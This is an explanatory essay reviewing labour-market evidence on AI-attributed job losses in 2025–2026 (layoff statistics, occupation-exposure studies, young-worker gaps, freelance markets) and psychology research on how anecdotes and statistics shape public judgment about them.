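American employers laid off or discharged 21.2 million people in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026). The bureau's monthly figures for 2026 range from 1.64 million to 1.79 million between May and September, and its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) gives 1.6 million for October. At about 1.7 million a month, layoffs from January to November would total nearly 19 million. The 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in those months are about 0.8 per cent of that total. The comparison is rough because the AI count includes planned cuts that employers may spread over years or drop.

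The cuts are smaller still as a share of all jobs. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces official figures, gives 6.9 million unemployed people in November and an unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent. That implies about 166 million people in work, so the cuts that employers attributed to AI amount to fewer than one job in 1,000. If everybody affected had become and remained unemployed, the unemployment rate would be less than a tenth of a percentage point higher.

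A change of that size is too small to distinguish from the ordinary movement of the figures. Spread evenly, the AI-attributed cuts come to about 13,000 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026) shows that in January 2026 a monthly change in total layoffs had to reach 237,000 to count as statistically significant. AI layoffs could have risen from zero to ten times the average rate without reaching that threshold. Between August and September total layoffs fell by 127,000, nearly as many as employers attributed to AI in 11 months. In early December the Labor Department lowered its earlier job totals for September and October by 78,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026), which equals six months of AI-attributed cuts.

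Hiring can also offset job losses in the employment total. Employers hired 5.4 million people in October, and someone who loses a job to AI and finds another within weeks does not change total employment.

For the same reasons, good months don't show that AI is harmless. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026 up to October, compared with 9,700 in 2025, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). In *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, Irwin (2026) reported that finance and professional services led October's job openings, under a headline about "AI-vulnerable fields". But firms in those fields might have advertised even more jobs without AI. Three days later, PBS News reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, but that figure doesn't show whether AI was responsible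 either.

### Comparing occupations

An effect that is tiny nationally can be large in one occupation. If 20,000 people lost their jobs to AI in an occupation of 200,000, employment there would fall by a tenth. Most studies therefore compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI, using a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose that at the end of 2022 a country has 100,000 telephone agents, whose work is highly exposed to AI, and 100,000 electricians, whose work is not. Three years later it has 96,000 agents, a fall of 4 per cent, and 105,000 electricians, a rise of 5 per cent. The economy has also changed in many other ways over those years, so an economist uses the electricians to estimate what would have happened to the agents without AI. The estimated effect of AI on the agents relative to the electricians is the difference between the two changes, −4 minus 5, which is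 −9 percentage points.

Real studies do this for many occupations at once, each with its own exposure score. Hartley and colleagues, whose survey of workers' fears also came with an analysis of employment data, use this equation:

$y_{ot} = \alpha_o + \delta_t + \beta\,(D_o \times Post_t) + \varepsilon_{ot}$

Here *y* is the outcome in occupation *o* and month *t*, such as the logarithm of the number of job adverts. α allows each occupation its own usual level, and δ removes changes common to all occupations in that month. *D* is the exposure score. *Post* is 0 until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 1 afterwards. The economists want to estimate β, which measures how much more the outcome changed after ChatGPT in an occupation whose score is one unit higher. ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

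β is the effect of AI only if the occupations would have moved in parallel without it. If agents had already been losing ground to electricians before 2022, or if a rise in interest rates hurt call centres more than building firms, the −9 would include those things as well. Economists check this by looking at earlier years, though parallel lines before 2022 can't guarantee parallel lines after it.

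Even when that assumption holds, the method measures only a difference between occupations. If AI eliminated 3 per cent of agents' jobs and 3 per cent of electricians' jobs, the loss would be included in δ and the estimate would be zero. The estimate can also be too large. Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that displaced workers who move into less exposed occupations widen the measured gap. When an agent retrains as an electrician, the number of agents falls by one and the number of electricians rises by one.

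Totals by occupation also don't show changes within a job. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tasks in 9.4 million American job adverts, and found that the advertised work became less exposed to AI from late 2023. Employers' shift towards other kinds of jobs explained 52 per cent of the change. About 39 per cent came from changes to the tasks listed for the same kinds of jobs, which a count of telephone agents would not show.

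### The 19 per cent gap for young workers

The best-known result from comparing occupations concerns people aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 against 110 for every 100 employed at the start). On data to July 2025, the same calculation gave 15 per cent.

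Nearly half of the 19 per cent gap among young workers comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure does not mean that AI has taken the jobs of 19 per cent of them. The gap also came from hiring, not dismissals. After 2022 the rate at which young people left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed group, but employers' hiring of them into exposed jobs fell behind. If AI is responsible, it has mostly harmed applicants rather than displaced people from jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent in the whole sample, and the study reports no evidence of widespread displacement.

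One finding does point towards AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where, according to Anthropic's published data, people mostly hand tasks over to its Claude models, but there was no such pattern where people mostly use the models as an aid. General weakness in office hiring would not obviously produce that difference.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. ADP's sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Education affects the estimate even more. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed group by about 18 percentage points. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to 9 points. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable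 from zero.

The smaller figure, 9 points, is hard to interpret because exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs. If graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, allowing for education removes a distortion, and 9 points is closer to the truth. But the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect if AI is good at the book knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so a graduate slump alone is a less likely explanation.

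### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Jobs exposed to AI began to deteriorate before ChatGPT came out, which is a problem for anyone who blames AI for the decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely people in each occupation were to claim benefits in each month from 2015 to October 2025. In exposed occupations, the risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off. The paper also uses millions of LinkedIn profiles to show that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that this gap too opened before ChatGPT. A study that treats November 2022 as the start of AI's influence may therefore attribute to AI a change that was already under way.

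Higher interest rates could also explain job losses blamed on AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and firms that pay more to borrow may hire fewer people. When Frank and colleagues ignored interest rates, they found a large rise in exposed workers' unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release. The extra rise almost vanished when they allowed rates to affect exposed and unexposed occupations differently. Job adverts for software developers fell sharply in 2022 and 2023, but this may be because technology firms had hired too many during the pandemic.

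Brynjolfsson has answered both points. Fortune (2026) reports his argument that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap. The gap also remains when the whole technology industry is excluded, which is hard to explain if over-hiring by technology firms was the main cause. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the August revision, adds that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It also notes that by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position, so the later fall is more than the end of a boom. But it presents these results as descriptive patterns, not as estimates of AI's effect.

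The studies disagree partly because they measure different people. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues' benefit records could stay flat while entry-level hiring collapsed. Their LinkedIn evidence is harder to dismiss because it covers graduates and shows the same early start.

Meng and Chen also cite Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau, who found a 12.4 per cent relative decline among workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. In a companion paper, Meng and Chen found that young workers in the same kinds of jobs also fell behind during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Employers may cut entry-level office hiring first when they become cautious. That explanation fits the widening in 2026 less well, because the economy was growing strongly. AI can't have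 caused the deterioration in early 2022, but it is a plausible cause of at least some of the widening since 2024.

#### Comparing workplaces in Denmark

A more direct test compares employers that adopted AI with employers that did not. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in Denmark by linking surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Frank and colleagues report that a second round of the research, published in 2026, found near-universal use of chatbots in workplaces that supported them, but no measurable effect on earnings.

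Young Danes in exposed jobs have also lost ground. But according to Meng and Chen, the second Danish study found that the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, one would expect the decline to be concentrated there. This is probably the best evidence against blaming AI for the young workers' gap, although it comes from another country. Another weakness is that an employer may stop hiring juniors in anticipation of AI without encouraging staff to use it.

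### Studies that found no clear effect

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing across the whole labour market. Its researchers reason that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes their first report, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found broad stability. A later report found that the mix was still not changing fast enough to suggest a massive shift, and that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. The Budget Lab's May 2026 report extended the comparison to the first quarter of that year and again found no clear relative decline in exposed occupations, as Meng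 and Chen note.

Hartley and colleagues studied job adverts using data from the company Lightcast up to February 2025, and job losses using the official household survey up to late 2025. To make the results easier to read, they converted exposure scores into the expected share of workers using AI in each occupation. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, adverts fell by an extra 2.7 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and the proportion of workers who moved from a job into unemployment each month rose by an extra 0.14 percentage points. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero.

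How much these null results rule out depends on their margins of error. The estimates exclude an extra fall in job adverts of more than about 8 per cent, and an extra rise in the monthly rate of job loss of more than about 0.37 percentage points. But the usual monthly rate is about 1.1 per cent, so the data can't exclude a rise of about a third. In a group of ten million workers, that would mean 37,000 extra people losing their jobs each month, nearly three times the average monthly number of job cuts that employers nationwide attributed to AI.

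One version of the analysis did find a statistically significant effect. When Hartley and colleagues used an exposure score from Anthropic, based on how people actually use Claude, adverts fell by 11 per cent for the same ten-point difference. They distrust this result because firms under pressure to cut costs may push staff to use AI, in which case that pressure would cause both the AI use and the fall in adverts. Their worry is fair, but a score based on actual use may also be better at identifying where AI does the work, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

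### How much displacement the null results leave possible

Meng and Chen asked how much displacement could have happened without these studies detecting it. They start from how little people used AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, Americans spent between 4.1 and 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI, and said that it saved them between 1.4 and 2.2 per cent of their hours. Over the period Meng and Chen study, the ratio of reported time saved to time spent using AI is about 0.36, or about 21 minutes saved per hour of use.

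Meng and Chen then consider the worst case, in which employers turn all the time saved into job cuts. If an occupation has 1,000 workers who use AI for a tenth of their time, their AI use adds up to the hours of 100 workers. At a savings rate of 0.36, AI would save the hours of 36 workers, and in the worst case 36 jobs would be lost.

Next they recalculated the Budget Lab's comparison from the household survey. The central estimate shows no loss, with exposed occupations growing about 1.3 per cent faster than the others. The margin of error runs from about 5 per cent slower to almost 8 per cent faster. Converted to the same scale as the worst case, the lower end is a loss of 0.39, or 39 jobs in the occupation of 1,000. That is more than the worst case of 36, so the data can't rule out that all the saved time became lost jobs. The gap is wider in a similar comparison by Bharat Chandar, who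 co-wrote the payroll study, with an upper limit of 0.45 against a worst case of 0.35.

The difference between 0.39 and 0.36 is small, and slightly more precise data could reverse the conclusion. In an earlier version of one calculation, which removed the pre-pandemic trend, Meng and Chen ruled out the worst case. When they increased the number of simulations from 499 to nearly two million, the limit moved to 0.38 and they could no longer rule it out. They also acknowledge choosing several of their methods after seeing results.

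The calculation also assumes that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's exposure. If they use it more evenly than that, comparing exposed and unexposed occupations reveals less, and the limit should be higher than 0.39. Use does look much more even across 22 broad groups of occupations. The Danish data, however, allow less displacement. Meng and Chen calculate that if only young workers lost jobs, at most about a third of the time saved in Denmark could have become job losses.

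#### Can both papers be right?

Hartley and colleagues write that their estimates rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. This does not contradict Meng and Chen's conclusion, because the two papers concern different amounts of job loss. The workers whom Hartley and colleagues surveyed put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 per cent on average. For a fifth of workers to lose their jobs in two years, nearly 1 per cent would have to lose them each month, which would almost double the usual rate of job loss. If such losses had fallen mainly on exposed occupations, the household survey would very probably have shown them.

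In Meng and Chen's worst case, employment is about 2 per cent lower. Spread over three years, that is about 0.06 per cent of workers a month. Hartley and colleagues' upper limit is 0.37 percentage points, so their method would not detect a change that small.

Two per cent of American employment is still more than three million jobs, many times the number that employers have attributed to AI. Nothing in the data suggests that that many jobs have been lost, and employers probably used much of the saved time for extra output, shorter queues or longer breaks. But the null results do not support the claim that job losses from AI are close to zero. The phrase "large-scale" also needs a number, because some readers would call a loss of three million jobs large-scale.

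### Freelance markets

AI's effect on hiring should be easier to see where employers can stop hiring immediately, as on freelance platforms. Clients there owe no notice or severance pay, so they can try a chatbot on one job and hire a person for the next. The platform also records each job as a separate advert with a date, a description and a price.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, compared adverts on a large freelance platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Within eight months, adverts for writing and coding work had fallen by 21 per cent relative to adverts for work that needs more manual effort. After image generators came out, adverts for image creation fell by 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues' review reports that other studies generally also found lower demand or earnings in freelance work such as writing and translation.

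A drop of a fifth within months of a product launch is harder to blame on interest rates than a slow change over several years. It also fits the translators' accounts of shrinking orders. But the platform's records cover adverts, so they don't show how many freelancers lost their income or whether some clients took their work elsewhere. Freelance writing is also close to a worst case, since clients buy it in small, self-contained pieces that a chatbot can attempt. The 21 per cent figure should not be applied to employees, whose jobs combine many tasks and cost money to end.

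### Data that trail the technology

Employment data take months to collect, and researchers take longer to analyse them. In the meantime AI keeps improving.

| Study | What it follows | Latest data |
|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | Job adverts | February 2025 |
| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment insurance claims | October 2025 |
| Hartley and colleagues | Moves from work to unemployment | Late 2025 |
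| Budget Lab | Employment by occupation | First quarter of 2026 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payrolls | June 2026 |

The Remote Labor Index shows how much can change in that time. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. A null result based on data from 2025 therefore describes an economy in which even the best agents failed almost all such projects, so it is poor evidence about what employers will do with agents that succeed at two in five.

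AI displaces a freelancer only when somebody adopts the system and stops paying the freelancer for the work. The index measures neither, so a score of 41.3 per cent does not show that AI has displaced 41.3 per cent of freelancers, or any of them. An index project comes with a clear brief and a finished example for comparison, whereas a client has to write the brief, notice when the result is wrong and take responsibility for it. If an agent fails three times in five, the client may still need a professional to tell the good results from the bad. Some clients will not have heard of the agent, and others have contracts or privacy rules that forbid its use. Lower prices may also lead clients to order more work, some of which will go to people.

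### Averages and individual cases

A study can correctly find that AI had no effect on employment in an occupation even if some workers in it lost their jobs to AI. Suppose the invented call centre replaces ten workers with software. Another firm uses the same software to answer calls more cheaply, wins new customers and hires ten people in the same occupation. The average effect on the occupation is zero, but this doesn't show that the ten workers at the first firm were wrong about why they lost their jobs.

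A null result can be compatible with thousands of job losses. Hartley and colleagues' margin of error leaves room for 37,000 extra losses a month in a group of ten million workers, which is more than any reporter is likely to find. Fifty documented cases, or even 500, therefore do not refute the null result.

Documented cases can conflict with employment statistics only when they show what share of workers was displaced. Suppose a union's complete records showed that software had displaced one in ten of the country's telephone agents, while an employment study ruled out a fall of more than 5 per cent in the number of agents. The two findings would seem to conflict. One of them could be wrong, or employers could have hired enough new agents to keep the overall fall within 5 per cent.

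## Experiments on how stories and emotion affect judgment

A reader may give very different weight to a worker's story and an employment statistic, even when both are accurate. People who distrust stories about AI layoffs often say that vivid stories draw attention away from statistics. Psychologists have tested several versions of this claim since the 1970s, mostly in experiments unrelated to work. They have good evidence that easily remembered examples bias people's sense of how common something is, but much weaker evidence that people care more about one victim than about many.

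### Examples that come easily to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, gave this shortcut its name and tested it. In one study, they played people a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. When 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Another 86 listeners wrote down the names they remembered, averaging 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

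With 19 names against 20, a slight bias in memory was enough to produce a wrong answer, so this study doesn't show that the errors are large. A second study comes closer to showing that. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first for most of the letters, and the median guess was that first place was twice as common. However, Tversky and Kahneman had picked letters for which judging by ease of recall gives the wrong answer. In the word count they used, only eight consonants were more common in third place, so a person who always answered "first" would have been right about most consonants. They accept that ease of recall is usually a sensible clue, because common things are easier to remember.

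Someone estimating how many companies have replaced staff with AI will probably think of Klarna, Salesforce and IBM, whose names come to mind easily, as Elizabeth Taylor's does. Relying on such examples could make the estimate too high, because newspapers repeat those stories so often. It could also make it too low, because nobody hears about the agency that sends its translators fewer documents. The availability heuristic predicts that people's estimates will follow what they have heard, whether that makes them too high or too low.

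People also remember stories longer than statistics. In an experiment reported in *Stories, statistics, and memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2023), the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73 per cent within a day, while the effect of a story faded by 32 per cent. A reader may therefore weigh a figure sensibly at first but remember little the next day except the anecdote printed beside it.

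### Neglect of base rates

A base rate is the share of a whole group that has some characteristic. Kahneman and Tversky's best-known test of whether people use base rates appears in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told some participants that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Participants then read short descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the chance that each one described an engineer.

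Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. Let *E* stand for engineer, *L* for lawyer and *D* for the description:

$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(L \mid D)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(D \mid L)}$

The first fraction on the right is the base rate, written as odds. The second measures how much better the description fits an engineer than a lawyer. One description contained nothing to distinguish the two professions, so its second fraction was 1 and the right answer was the base rate, which was 30 per cent in one group and 70 per cent in the other. People gave those answers when they had no description, but after they read this one, the median answer in both groups was 50 per cent.

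But people don't always neglect base rates. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, suspected that the result depended on how participants understood the problem. Participants in the original experiment had only been told that the descriptions were drawn at random. When participants drew the descriptions from an urn themselves and could see that the draw was random, they made much better use of the base rate. In ordinary life, people rarely pick the stories they tell at random.

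A journalist looking for a translator who has lost work to AI will find one whether there are 1,000 or 100,000 of them. The story is about equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and a careful reader's estimate of the number should hardly change. But the story can reasonably change the mind of a reader who thought that no translator had lost any work to AI.

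### Cases beside a figure

News articles often give a problem's base rate alongside a few individual cases. Communication researchers Dolf Zillmann and Hans-Bernd Brosius use the term "exemplification" for letting individual cases represent a larger group. To study its effects, researchers typically give all participants an article with the same figures, change only the cases, and ask how common the problem is. When Rhonda Gibson and Zillmann did this with an article about carjacking, readers who saw cases in which the victim died overestimated how often carjackings are fatal.

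An article might report that 5 per cent of translators lost most of their work last year and quote four translators, all of whom did. If exemplification works here as it did with carjacking, readers will estimate the share at well above 5 per cent. Balancing the quotations would only partly help, because even one such translator among four is 25 per cent. A representative set would need 19 translators who did not lose most of their work for each one who did, which is too many for most readers.

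Telling readers that a case is unusual may not help much either. In an experiment by Hamill and colleagues (1980), summarised in Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, people viewed welfare less positively after reading one vivid story about a person who abused the system. This happened whether the researchers had described that person as typical or atypical of welfare recipients. But this was a change in attitude, and someone can think worse of a system after reading about one abuse without believing that abuse is common.

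### One victim or many

The identifiable victim effect is a greater willingness to help a particular person than to help people who appear only as numbers. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports studies in which people at a university in Pennsylvania earned five one-dollar bills for completing an unrelated survey, then received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger, and included her picture. The other gave figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. In the first study, which had 121 participants, those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the figures gave an average of $1.17.

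Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the figures. The lesson narrowed the gap between the two only because people gave less to Rokia.

A later study with 159 people added a letter that contained both Rokia's story and the figures. It raised $1.43 per person on average, compared with $2.38 for the story alone and $1.14 for the figures alone. Adding statistics weakened the story's effect, whereas the usual complaint is that stories distract people from statistics. If the result carried over to journalism, an article that combined a dismissed worker's account with national employment data would move readers less than the account alone.

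The whole effect is now in doubt. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the research and did not find it, and an online catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, records the outcome as failed. Effects here are usually measured by partial eta squared, the share of variation in giving that a factor explains after setting aside the study's other factors. In the first study by Small and colleagues, it was 6 per cent for whether the letter presented Rokia or the figures. Maier and colleagues estimated it at zero, with a margin of error reaching only 0.3 per cent. The original study had about 30 people for each combination of letter and lesson, so chance could have strongly influenced its averages.

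Maier and colleagues also re-examined an earlier meta-analysis, which had pooled 41 results from other studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Even taken at face value, that correlation would explain only a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in helping. The three studies best able to detect an effect had found almost none. After allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, Maier and colleagues put the correlation at 0.002. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that a wider review found the effect also did not replicate in field experiments.

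This research therefore does not justify claiming that the public cares more about "Lindsay", the strategist who lost her job at Oracle, than about the other people in the company's 21,000 job cuts. A larger donation to Rokia also would not show that the donor had misjudged how many children were hungry. Small and colleagues similarly write that there is no correct amount for such a gift, and that the bias lies only in treating similar lives inconsistently.

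### Do anecdotes persuade people more than statistics?

Many researchers have given some people an anecdote and others a statistic in support of the same conclusion, to see which is more persuasive. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled the results of 61 papers and found that neither kind of evidence was always more persuasive. Anecdotes had more influence when people were emotionally involved, for example because the threat was severe, the subject was health or the issue affected them personally. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild, the subject was not health or the issue affected other people.

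Statistics should have an advantage when the subject is job loss to AI, because it isn't a health issue, but stories may still persuade people who feel seriously threatened by it. It is a serious threat to a telephone agent whose employer has just bought an automated answering system, and hardly a threat to a retired electrician reading the same article. If the pattern holds for jobs, the agent would give more weight to a colleague's story and the electrician to the employment figures. This might explain why people who have seen the same evidence disagree about it, though nobody seems to have tested that.

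Stories and statistics may also affect different things. A meta-analysis of environmental messages, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), found that narratives increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances. A worker could decide to retrain after hearing a friend's story without changing her estimate of how many jobs AI has taken.

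These comparisons call for some of the same caution as research on the identifiable victim effect. UK Fundraising reports that, according to the review of charity research, meta-analyses built only on published studies probably overstate effects. The comparisons also measure persuasion rather than error, so a statistic that persuades people of something false would count as effective.

### Experiments on AI and jobs

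The few experiments about AI and jobs mostly tested forecasts, political statements or factual information, so they are only indirect evidence about stories.

#### When the jobs will go

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people would worry more about AI job losses if they seemed closer. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, and the fourth read no date. According to their abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job losses, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

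Together, the three forecasts increased concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change people's views on policy. According to UC Merced's press release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry about losing a job. The researchers' guess, made after seeing the results, is that people may have found the distant date more believable. The release's title overstates the finding, since the experiment measured whether forecasts changed people's worry, not whether they worried in the first place.

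The experiment is good evidence that making the threat sound imminent does not by itself change what people want from government. But an expert forecast with a date is quite unlike a story about a person, so the experiment can't show how a detailed account of one dismissal would have affected their views.

#### Political statements in three countries

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They preregistered it, publicly recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs from AI and automation in the optimistic statement, warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions in the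 pessimistic one, and did both in the third.

In the group that read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The table gives each statement's effect relative to that group, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses when giving reasons | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
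| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The statements moved opinion in the expected directions, but not by much. The largest effect was on how often participants mentioned job losses. That effect is the easiest to produce, because they had just read about job losses and had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. Few people read a politician's speech that carefully when they come across it online.

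None of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition on Change.org, and only about 3 per cent of participants went on to sign. According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". That fits the results for the optimistic and balanced statements but not for the pessimistic one, which most resembles the warnings people usually worry about. The statements also had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs.

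About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups in their demand for intervention. If the participants were split evenly, each group had about 750 people. With groups that size, the researchers would probably have detected the 6.7-point effect if it had fully persisted, but they could easily have missed an effect half as large.

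Some of the most useful results come from questions that participants answered before reading any statement. In the comparison group, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Only 24 per cent knew that language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, fewer than the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three answers. About 12 per cent estimated the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country fairly closely, and most guessed too high. A story can't displace a statistic the reader never knew, and not knowing the statistic may be the more common situation for many people.

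#### Information about a person's own job

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Giving people scientific information about the likely effects reduced these concerns. It also changed which policies they wanted, but in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. An experiment could therefore find almost no average change in policy views even though many individuals had changed their minds.

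Information also seems to matter more when it concerns a person's own work. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers the probability of job loss in their occupation, which changed the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos changed support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

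Menon and Zhang's forecasts covered many professions at once, which might be why they had no such effect on policy views. That explanation would fit the finding by Freling and colleagues that personal involvement changes how people respond to evidence, as well as the greater fear among people who use AI heavily at work. But the experiments differ in too many other ways for comparing them to show whether it is right. A video of software doing someone's job is also both vivid and informative, so a worker who changes her mind after watching one may be responding to the drama or to the facts.

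#### News about firms

*Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, by Heinrich, Archer and Witko, has the design closest to real coverage of layoffs. They planned two linked experiments in Britain and the United States using news about firms that people in each region would know. The stories would vary in whether the firm was growing or shrinking and whether it was laying off workers. The researchers expected layoffs to attract readers and worsen their view of AI even when the firm was doing well, but their conference abstract reports no results.

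If they are right, a story about a profitable company replacing 50 people would lower readers' opinion of AI about as much as the same story about a failing company. That might be reasonable, since the 50 people lose their jobs either way, and a reader who cares mainly about them has little reason to be reassured by the company's profits.

### From charity and crime to AI job losses

Availability is the finding most likely to apply to AI and jobs, because it concerns how people estimate frequency in general, and the early experiments used neutral subjects such as the letter K. Exemplification probably applies too, since an article about layoffs combines figures and individual cases in the same way as an article about carjacking. The identifiable victim effect is a poor basis for any claim about AI, because researchers have struggled to reproduce it even in experiments about helping hungry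 children.

Whether a story distorts a reader's judgment depends on what the reader already believed. Suppose two people read an accurate account of Liu, the Beijing map-data worker whose department closed after his employer automated data collection. One believes that AI has already taken a fifth of all office jobs, and the other believes that it has never taken any. If the first reader raises her estimate, she moves further from the employment statistics, which would very probably have shown a loss that large. The second reader corrects a mistake if he raises his estimate from zero. An experimenter who measured only the average change would count both changes as the same effect.

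Battiston and colleagues call their participants "overly pessimistic" about AI and jobs, but their question about AI was about the next five years, so the answers can't be checked yet. To measure distortion, researchers need a question with a known answer. They could invent an occupation, give every participant an article saying that software had displaced 5 per cent of its workers, and vary how many displaced workers the article quoted. A week later, they could ask participants what the percentage was and see whether the answers were further from 5 per cent when the article had quoted more workers.

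Replacing stories with numbers won't always bring people closer to the truth. Uchino-Beach's careful essay about losing her job gives several reasons to doubt that AI was the whole cause. A reader might forget the essay and remember instead that 53 per cent of laid-off workers thought AI had played a part in their layoff, a statistic made up mostly of suspicions.

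## How news and social media tell the story

Unlike participants in an experiment, who all read what the researchers chose, the public reads what editors publish, what other people share and what a platform's software recommends. Researchers have measured some of this by counting words, clicks and shares. These counts can identify which messages spread most widely, but checking whether a message is true requires tracing its claims to their source.

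### Attention on X

*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) tested whether optimistic posts about AI and work get more attention than posts about job losses. In May 2026, Bose chose ten well-known accounts for a "capital" side, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google, and ten for a "labour" side, mostly technology journalists and commentators. Each post scored one point per like, two per repost and 1.5 per quote. Across 96 posts containing words related to AI or layoffs, the capital side's average score was 3.12 times the labour side's.

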